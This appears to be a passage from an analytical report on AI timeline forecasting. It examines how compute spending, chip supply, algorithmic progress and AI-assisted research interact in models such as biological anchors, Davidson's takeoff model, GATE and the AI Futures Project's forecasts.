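Every row assumes that all five labs quadruple their compute each year, which may be too fast for some of them. But the labs would struggle to get enough compute well before 100%, because five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and they also want chips for advertising, recommendations and other cloud customers.

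Once labs can no longer take a larger share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For it to keep quadrupling each year, the chip industry would have to quadruple its yearly output. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so capex would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year (4 divided by 1.3). Compute per dollar seems to have risen faster than that in 2025, when compute tripled while hyperscaler capex grew 70%. At that year's ratio, capex would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year. Epoch says it would have to more than double. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, even 2.3-fold annual growth would bring capex to about $12 trillion in 2030, roughly a tenth of the world's current economic output.

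The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to raise their capital spending by 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. But TrendForce expects growth of only 60% in 2027. Some of that increase will pay for more expensive components, as EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) notes, so compute will grow less than the budgets suggest.

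### Bigger projects take longer

In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that growth would slow even before money ran out. Investors who are unsure of the returns will pay for one step, see whether it earns anything and then decide on the next. The bigger the step, the longer they wait for an answer:

| One lab's investment in compute | What it has to arrange | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
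| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

The lead time rises by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, or about a year for each tenfold increase. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute and was expanding it by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that pace a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect longer lead times to delay it to about 2035.

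Less than two tenfold steps produce a five-year delay because the increases in lead time accumulate. Each round of expansion is 2.2-fold growth, or about a third of a tenfold step, so it takes four months longer than the one before. The first takes 12 months, the second 16, the third 20, and so on. A lab needs a little over five rounds, or about nine years, to get from $15 billion to $1 trillion. If each tenfold step added only four months to the lead time, the lab would reach $1 trillion in 2032. Edelman and Ho consider a smaller effect of that kind plausible.

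The argument also concerns a lab's total compute, and a lab can keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by giving them a larger share of it. Builders can shorten lead times too. xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money.

The weakest assumption is that investors wait to see returns before committing more money. Anthropic has signed compute contracts that run to 2045, long before anyone can know what the early ones will earn. There is little sign of the slowdown so far. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about 3-fold a year, and the record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. But those projects belong in the middle rows of the table. The long delays come at the scale that requires new chip factories, which no lab has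 yet reached alone.

### Shortages and new chip designs

In some months labs have had the money for more chips but couldn't get them. A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* traces the limit on AI chip production in 2025 to advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and to the fast memory itself. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capex was not buying enough compute to meet demand. In the third quarter the four biggest spenders spent over $210 billion on capex, 84% more than a year earlier, yet Microsoft cut its plan for the year by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). When supply is this tight, extra money mostly raises prices. Rents for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

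Local opposition has been a smaller obstacle so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20 American data center projects canceled in the first quarter of 2026, and $85 billion worth canceled over three years. By comparison, the same four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion this year.

A change in chip design could also make usable computing power grow faster than these projections suggest. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that an H100-equivalent measures only the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. When Epoch included memory and communication between chips, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for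 peak operations. Designs that put more memory next to the processor could widen that gap without more money or electricity. They would mostly help with running models, but they would also help with training, because reinforcement learning consists mostly of running the model.

### Flat spending still buys more compute

"Spending stops growing" and "compute stops growing" are very different forecasts. Suppose the chips sold each year have been growing 2.5-fold in computing power, spending then goes flat, chips keep getting 30% more cost-effective and each lasts five years. The stock grows like this:

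| Years after spending goes flat | Growth in that year | Total compute, start = 1 | Total on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 56% | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 45% | 4.0 | 16 |
| 5 | 30% | 7.1 | 98 |

Compute growth slows at once but never stops, because each year's purchases add to those of earlier years. After five years the world has seven times as much compute as at the start, compared with almost a hundred times as much if the earlier trend had continued.

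Spending would have to fall much further to keep the stock of compute flat. Most of the world's AI chips are new, so few wear out each year. If everybody stopped buying tomorrow, the stock in this example would shrink by only 15% in three years, then collapse in the fourth and fifth. Labs would therefore still have a lot of compute for some time after a crash, if they could pay for electricity and rent. A lab could also move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, so it could double its research compute once, but it would lose its revenue.

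### Better methods need compute too

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that if investment failed to earn revenue, training compute would grow much more slowly and progress would depend more on algorithms. A simple calculation suggests that progress would then continue at about half its current speed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows roughly 10 times a year and that the largest training runs grow 4 times, which implies that better algorithms contribute a factor of 2.5. If spending stayed flat, then once the stock of chips had stabilized, better hardware would contribute a factor of 1.3 a year. Effective compute would then grow about 3.3 times a year, which is about half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

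The calculation treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute. But researchers find better methods by running experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If compute grows more slowly, so does the number of ideas researchers can test, or the scale at which they can test them.

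Some methods also pay off only at scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the switch to transformers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability is

C = min(A, T)·T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 200 then adds nothing until someone buys more compute.

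Reality is surely milder, and Cunningham and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that the pattern is a law of nature. Labs may have found methods that work well at large scale because they expected to have a lot of compute. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that improve small training runs, as many university groups already do. This shift would take time, and nobody knows how much such methods could achieve.

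### How long a slowdown would delay AI

The most detailed estimate of the delay uses METR's time horizons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two assumptions. The time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic factor A. And A improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments, λ is how strongly more experiments speed up discovery, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After a while, A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If experiments and training keep constant shares of a lab's research compute, then

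growth of Y = γ·(1 + λ/β)·growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Their estimate of γ is 0.454, and they take λ/β to be about 0.95, so the multiplier is 0.89. If compute quadruples every year, time horizons double about every seven months, which is what METR observed from 2019 to 2025. If compute only doubles every year, they take almost 14 months to double.

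To estimate dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which slow down from about 2028. With that slowdown, agents that succeed half the time on month-long tasks arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones slip further because more of the compute growth they depend on falls in the slow period. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later would slip by one year, and one due four years later would slip by four.

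The evidence for the constant γ comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same method but different amounts of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, or 95% after an adjustment for training some models on too little or too much text. The line flattened slightly at its upper end, and when Whitfill and colleagues allowed for that, the delay in reaching week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to their model had a smaller effect. Halving the growth of compute then cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

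The projected dates already look too late because the baseline was too slow. From 2024, time horizons doubled about twice as fast as before, with no matching jump in the growth of compute. This is also a problem for the theory, because it shows that the ratio between growth in time horizons and growth in compute can change when labs find a method as productive as reinforcement learning. The theory may still be right that a slowdown in compute would reduce the pace of progress by a large fraction, whatever the current pace is.

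Some models make progress less dependent on compute growth. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the amount of research compute sets the speed of progress, and quadrupling it only doubles that speed. Research also becomes ten times as productive between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses top experts. If that stretch takes 18 months while compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's similar model, it would take about 32 months with compute frozen from the start. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, frozen compute would eventually bring progress close to a standstill.

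The two models differ so much because *Agreements Have a Clock* includes AI's help with research, while Whitfill and colleagues leave it out. They say their forecast fails if AI labor can replace experiments.

### Feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress could keep accelerating with no outside help. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a feedback loop gives the loop's strength, which is the further improvement that a 1% improvement produces. If that is 0.5%, the next round adds only 0.25% and so on, so the effect fades. Progress keeps accelerating when the further improvement is more than 1%, because each round then adds more than the last.

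In the research loop, better algorithms make more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms. In the economic loop, more capable models raise revenue or output, which pays for the compute and data to improve models further. The extra compute can go into training or research. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all these channels add up to more than 1, so no single channel has to exceed 1.

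The paper's calibration covers only the research loop, partly because economic loops are slower. It uses the public version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7. The loop reaches a strength of 1 if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive in the spring of 2026. Spread over the 16 points gained since February 2025, that is 9% per point, or a strength of about 0.6. If their productivity only doubled, the strength is about 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, but also that the loop's strength is rising.

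With the research loop at 0.6, the economic channels would need to supply only 0.4. On Whitfill and colleagues' figures, 1% more compute lengthens time horizons by about 0.9%, so it would be enough if each 1% increase in time horizon raised a lab's revenue, and therefore its compute, by about 0.45%. A successful lab could plausibly achieve this for a while. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew almost sixfold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, although much of this growth came from customers starting to use capabilities that models already had.

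Funding compute growth from revenue gets harder as labs grow. A lab can buy more compute at a steady price only while it buys a small share of the world's chips. Once the leading labs use most of them, more revenue mainly bids up the price until the industry builds more factories. The feedback loop between revenue and compute then depends on AI's effect on the whole economy, where the evidence is much weaker. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their company's productivity or employment over the past three years.

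### Whether AI researchers could make up the difference

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a research loop of strength s, where s is below 1, multiplies the progress that comes from adding chips and staff by 1/(1 − s), which is 2.5 when s is 0.6. If chips and staff grew half as fast and s stayed the same, progress would still halve in the long run. To keep the old pace, s would have to rise to 0.8, so each capability point would have to add about 12% to research productivity instead of 9%. That is a modest change in a number that nobody has measured well, so AI-assisted research could plausibly offset a halving of growth in chips and staff. If that growth stopped completely, keeping the old pace would require 15%, which corresponds to an s of 1.

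Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling about every month. OpenAI had said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

Spending more on agents does not guarantee better results. METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, a task where each 1% improvement by human contributors cost roughly $2,500. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but had nearly stopped finding more after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. If that pattern holds for frontier research, agents will quickly exhaust the easy ideas and leave the expensive ones to people. Agents also run on the same chips as the experiments they propose, so a lab short of compute has to choose between using it to generate more ideas and using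 it to test them.

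## How published forecasts combine the two assumptions

Most published forecasts of general AI compare the effective compute it would require with the effective compute that labs will be able to afford. Let R be the requirement, C₀ the effective compute of today's largest training run, and g the factor by which effective compute grows each year. General AI then arrives after t years, where

t = log(R/C₀)/log(g)

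The technology assumption determines R and the part of g that comes from better methods. The investment assumption determines the rest of g. Some forecasters fix a spending path in advance, while others model spending as depending on what AI can do.

### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She had few test results to extrapolate, so she used biology to estimate how much computation the training would require. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, about 10^24 FLOP. Her highest was the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. She put most of the weight on estimates in between, for a neural network roughly as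 powerful as a brain, and kept 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were too low.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with the results of a forecasting tournament, explains that the compute requirement is for architectures available in 2020. The forecast represents later inventions only as a gradual fall in the compute needed.

Cotra assumed a fixed spending path, in which the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025 and the cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's yearly output. She also assumed that compute per dollar would double every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three and a half years. Her median date was 2052. Aggressive assumptions moved it to 2036, and conservative ones moved it to 2100. Hadshar, who wrote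 the comparison, treats this range as a 90% confidence interval for the median.

Both inputs have grown faster than Cotra assumed. Epoch AI puts the growth of investment in the largest training run at about 3 times a year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms contribute about 3.5 times a year. To see how much each matters, suppose that the requirement is ten orders of magnitude above today's largest run, that her algorithmic halving takes three years, and that nothing hits a ceiling:

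| Assumptions | Growth of effective compute per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.35 times | 27 |
| Faster spending only | 5.0 times | 14 |
| Faster algorithms only | 6.5 times | 12 |
| Both faster | 14 times | 9 |

Faster growth also makes the forecast depend less on the choice of biological anchor. Each tenfold increase in the computing requirement adds 2.7 years at Cotra's growth rate but less than one year at the fastest rate in the table. The dates implied by her lowest and highest anchors are therefore 46 years apart at her rate and 15 years apart at the fastest.

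### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept the idea of a compute requirement but asked how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to automating all of them. The answer depends on how much more effective compute full automation requires than 20% automation, and on how fast effective compute grows. If full automation requires 10,000 times as much, the transition takes four years when effective compute grows tenfold a year, and almost eight when it grows 3.25-fold.

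In Davidson's model, the growth of effective compute speeds up because AI takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms, and because developers spend more once AI has shown its economic value. His central estimate for the transition was about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later, according to Alexander's summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted general AI in 2040. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, reports that compute and algorithms have since improved faster than those settings implied, and that correcting them moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth therefore brought the date forward by about ten years, with no change in the assumption about what general AI requires.

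### GATE, where investment is a result

Spending is an output of the model in *GATE* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary investment, chips and research so as to maximize the present value of future consumption. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of all tasks:

share = f₀ + (1 − f₀)·(1 − log₁₀(T/C)/Δ)

Here f₀ is the share of tasks automated at the start, C is the effective compute of the largest training run, T is the effective compute needed to automate every task, and Δ is the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute between the first noticeable automation and full automation. If f₀ is 10% and Δ is 5, a model with a hundredth of T can do 64% of tasks. Models can also do more tasks by reasoning for longer. In the paper's example, using 100 times as much computation per task has the same effect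 as ten times as much training compute.

Automation raises output, and the planner invests part of the extra output in more chips, so successful automation helps fund more of it. The effect is so strong that with default settings the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI. Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), calls this unrealistic and recommends treating the results as qualitative. But the spending makes sense for the planner, who, unlike any real investor, knows for certain that enough compute will automate everything.

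In an optional version of GATE, the planner is unsure whether AI will ever be able to do every task. The planner considers several automation curves that look the same at first, some of which level off before full automation. For example, the planner might initially give a 60% chance to full automation, 20% to a plateau at 30% of tasks, and 20% to a plateau at 60%. When AI passes 30%, the planner rules out the first plateau and becomes 75% confident of full automation. When AI passes 60%, the planner becomes certain of it. Early investment is lower than in the standard version and increases as the evidence comes in, so uncertainty about the technology delays automation even if full automation is possible.

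This is the closest any of these forecasts comes to joining the two assumptions. However, the true curve in GATE must always reach full automation, so the model can show the effect of investors' fear of a plateau but not the effect of an actual plateau.

The planner also has no competitors. Competition could push real spending above what the planner would choose, but labs can't capture all the benefits of their research, which could push it below. With median settings, GATE gives a date of 2034.

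### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project dropped the biological anchors and set its requirement by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. Its model has three stages. AI first automates all of a lab's coding. It then develops research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher and makes human AI researchers obsolete. Finally, it improves itself until it is far better than people at nearly everything, although in some simulations this stage stalls until labs get more compute.

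The modelers fix a schedule for growth in compute and staff in advance, and they expect that growth to slow. Projecting slower growth in both pushed the forecast date for superhuman coding back by about one year compared with the group's earlier model. Other changes pushed it back by about four more years, half of which came from the modelers expecting less help from AI before it could automate all coding.

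Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modelers, found that his date for the full automation of coding was more sensitive to assumptions about the technology. He assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less effective compute than the one before. When he replaced this with a steady exponential, the date moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time seen since the arrival of reinforcement learning, the date was 2030.

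Kokotajlo's forecast for that milestone had moved to mid-2028 by April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A much larger change followed in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would make AI's contribution a factor of 1.7 on a logarithmic scale. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

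All of these forecasters now expect AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

In one method, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the automation of AI research. This is a weak basis for a date, because if fewer than 40 of 1,000 simulations fit the estimate, the model may be wrong, and the few that fit may do so for the wrong reasons. The researchers looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. They also used simpler extrapolations of recent trends, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the filtered simulations alone.

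These 2027 dates depend little on financing. Labs have already ordered most of the chips they will use next year, so a fall in investment would mainly affect later progress. Financing could matter more if AI is not the only cause of the speed-up. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, some of the speed-up that the modelers credit to AI came from spending and would fade when spending slowed.

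Tadepalli also objects that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. An AI that can do all AI research may still lack the data to master other kinds of work, and collecting that data could take a long time. This is a good reason to trust the forecast for AI research more than the forecast for general AI.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly regards the METR report as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute. If progress did keep accelerating this way, investment would hardly matter once AI research was automated.

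### Assumptions compared with what happened

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending on the largest training run | Cotra: 1.4 times a year after 2025 | About 3 times a year on the trend up to 2025 |
| Gain from better algorithms | Cotra: 1.2 to 1.4 times a year | 3.5 times (Whitfill and colleagues) or 6 times (Ho and colleagues) |
| Growth in the leading lab's compute | AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*: 3.4 times a year | OpenAI's quadrupled in 2025 |
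| Share of world output spent on AI | *GATE*: 20% at once | About 0.8% in 2026, counting nine large cloud companies |
| AI speeds up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues: under 4% | METR's estimates imply that it did |

Cotra's forecast put both spending and algorithmic progress too low, while GATE put spending far too high because it assumed a planner with no uncertainty.

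AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, slightly underestimated compute but overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Because compute was not below the forecast, the shortfall probably came from overestimating how much progress labs would make with a given amount of compute, which is an error about technology.

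Most other forecasters were too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone, including himself, had expected less. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

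The outcome also depends on whether one measures AI on benchmarks or in work inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the task length implied by capability scores was 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. For the original AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. Messy company work is closer than a benchmark to what general AI would have to do, so these gaps are a serious reason for caution about using benchmarks to set the requirement. They don't refute METR's estimate of faster research, since AI can speed up researchers a lot without finishing long tasks alone.

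### Can effective compute cross a change of technology?

All these forecasts measure progress on a single scale of effective compute. The scale depends on a reference method, so critics doubt that it still works when the technology changes. Suppose the present technology levels off at 60% of tasks and a successor can do 70%. No amount of compute would let the old method match the new one, so the compute-equivalent gain is infinite. The forecast formula then can't give a useful date, because R doesn't exist for the old technology and nobody has measured it for the new one.

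Even without a hard ceiling, a single number can leave out important differences. *GATE* acknowledges that some improvements make existing abilities cheaper, while others allow AI to do new things without making the old ones much cheaper. Physical limits can matter too. The paper cites a study that found that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. At the recent growth rate of 4.6 times a year, a developer that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in early 2025 would reach the lower end of that range in early 2028. Adding chips would then help less than the number of operations they can perform suggests.

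Epoch AI replies in *GATE* that few other factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for better software, and that nobody yet understands efficiency gains and new capabilities well enough to model them separately. Users can also change the automation curve to any other shape. This flexibility is a fair defense of the model as a tool, but users still have to guess the shape, which is what the critics dispute.

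Kokotajlo replies that AI has overcome one supposed limitation after another for ten years. He takes two remaining limitations seriously, in learning on the job and in learning from little data, but doubts that AI must overcome either one to automate most AI research. Labs could compensate with very long working memory, frequent retraining and data from all the agents they have deployed. He expects AI to find new paradigms soon after it has sped up research.

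If Kokotajlo is right, the scale has to hold only until AI can automate AI research, and a change of technology after that would come quickly. But this assumes that automated researchers could find a successor to LLMs. If finding one takes the kind of learning that LLMs lack, they could improve existing methods for years without finding it. METR's evidence supports Kokotajlo on ordinary AI research, but there is still no evidence on whether AI could discover a different technology.

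The AI Futures Project also responds in practice by revising its forecasts often. It applies Lindy's law to trends, so it wouldn't confidently extend a recent trend for decades. In its four forecasts in the year to November 2026, the modelers responded to evidence within weeks, but a forecast that changes by a year or more within a few months is of limited use to anyone planning a power station.

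### Why the two assumptions move together

A forecaster could estimate the chance that the technology works and the chance that spending continues, then multiply the two. Multiplying them is correct only if they are independent, and there are several reasons to think they aren't.

If AI technology disappoints, it earns less revenue and investors spend less on it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes this effect in its scenarios for 2030. If trends continue, the largest training cluster costs $200 billion. If AI progress disappoints, developers finish the clusters already under construction but build nothing larger, and the largest costs about $30 billion. If investors become convinced that widespread automation is imminent, the largest costs $1 trillion. A dollar buys the same amount of compute in every scenario, so the largest cluster in the most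 successful scenario has about 33 times the compute of the largest in the least successful.

Forecasters also use revenue as evidence about the technology. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that fourfold growth in AI revenue during 2026 would shorten his forecast and twofold growth or less would lengthen it. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew almost sixfold in the year to the third quarter. If revenue had stalled, he would have had reason to doubt the technology at the same time as investors had reason to stop funding it.

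Spending also influences which technology labs pursue. A researcher whose idea runs badly on the chips labs already have will struggle to test it at scale. Heavy spending makes labs more likely to reach general AI with the present technology, if that is possible. If it isn't, the spending may delay the discovery of a successor. A crash in investment could then help unconventional research by making it cheaper to hire talented people and buy used chips.

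A much more efficient method could move spending in either direction. Suppose a new method does the same work with a tenth of the compute, and labs pass the whole saving on to customers. If demand has a constant price elasticity of ε, meaning that a 1% price cut raises sales by about ε%, total demand for compute changes by a factor of

10^(ε − 1)

Demand for compute falls to about a third if ε is 0.5, leaving many chips idle, and more than triples if ε is 1.5. Demand has grown enormously while the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen sharply, which suggests a high ε. This evidence is imperfect because models also became more capable and some customers bought AI for the first time. Even if total demand rose, a method that needed different chips could leave the old ones unused. If general AI could run on a gaming GPU, as Byrnes suggests, data center owners might lose a great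 deal of money even in the year that AI succeeded.

The two assumptions are more likely to both hold or both fail than if they were independent, but the correlation is weak. Hyperscalers might keep buying chips for ordinary cloud work even if LLMs disappoint, and lenders might withdraw for reasons unrelated to AI.

### An illustrative case

This example uses invented numbers to show how dependence affects a forecast. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the current technology is enough for general AI. Spending has a 70% chance of continuing to grow if the technology is enough, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The overall chance that spending keeps growing is then 54%.

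Suppose training compute grows by a factor of 4 each year while spending keeps growing, and by a factor of 1.3, from better chips alone, if spending goes flat. Better methods multiply that yearly factor by 2.5 if the technology suffices. If it falls short, assume that improvements to it add nothing and that no successor arrives within four years.

| Technology | Spending | Probability | Probability if independent | Growth of effective compute per year | Growth over four years |
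|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffices | Keeps growing | 0.42 | 0.32 | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| Suffices | Goes flat | 0.18 | 0.28 | 3.25 times | 112 times |
| Falls short | Keeps growing | 0.12 | 0.22 | 4 times | 256 times |
| Falls short | Goes flat | 0.28 | 0.18 | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |

Treating the assumptions as independent understates the chance of both extremes. It gives the best outcome a 32% chance instead of 42%, and the worst an 18% chance instead of 28%. Either way, the median is 256-fold growth and the average on a logarithmic scale is about 290-fold. A forecaster who ignores the dependence can therefore have a sound central estimate but be much too confident in it.

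Over four years, continued spending growth multiplies effective compute by about 90, and a technology that keeps improving multiplies it by 39. The chance that the technology suffices still affects the forecast more than the chance of continued spending, because good technology also makes continued spending more likely. Raising the technology's chance from 60% to 70% multiplies the geometric mean of effective compute by 1.73, compared with 1.44 if the two assumptions were independent. Raising the chance of continued spending by ten points, regardless of the technology, multiplies it by 1.57.

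The comparison also depends on the growth rates. If better methods contribute a factor of 3.5 a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, the technology's direct effect over four years rises from 39-fold to 150-fold, well above the effect of spending. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 6 a year, it is about 1,300-fold. The example also exaggerates the early effect of flat spending. Because chips accumulate, compute could grow about 5.5-fold in the first four years instead of 2.9-fold, which would reduce the effect of spending from about 90-fold to 47-fold. The technology assumption therefore matters more than the spending assumption on most reasonable settings.

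The technology assumption also determines whether any amount of compute is enough. Suppose that, if the current technology suffices, general AI needs 100 times today's effective compute. Labs would then reach it within four years whether or not spending keeps growing, so the chance of general AI by then is 60%, and the dependence between the two assumptions makes no difference. If general AI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, labs would take three years with growing spending but almost six with flat spending. Reaching it within four years then requires both assumptions to hold, and the chance is 42%. Wrongly treating the assumptions as independent would give 32%.

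The example leaves out the possibility of reaching general AI through a successor, which needs its own estimate. If the current technology fell short and a successor were discovered after four years, labs could train it with 256 times today's compute if spending had kept growing, but only about three times if spending had gone flat. On Alexander's view, that difference could determine how soon general AI follows the discovery, while on Byrnes's view today's chips would already be more than enough.
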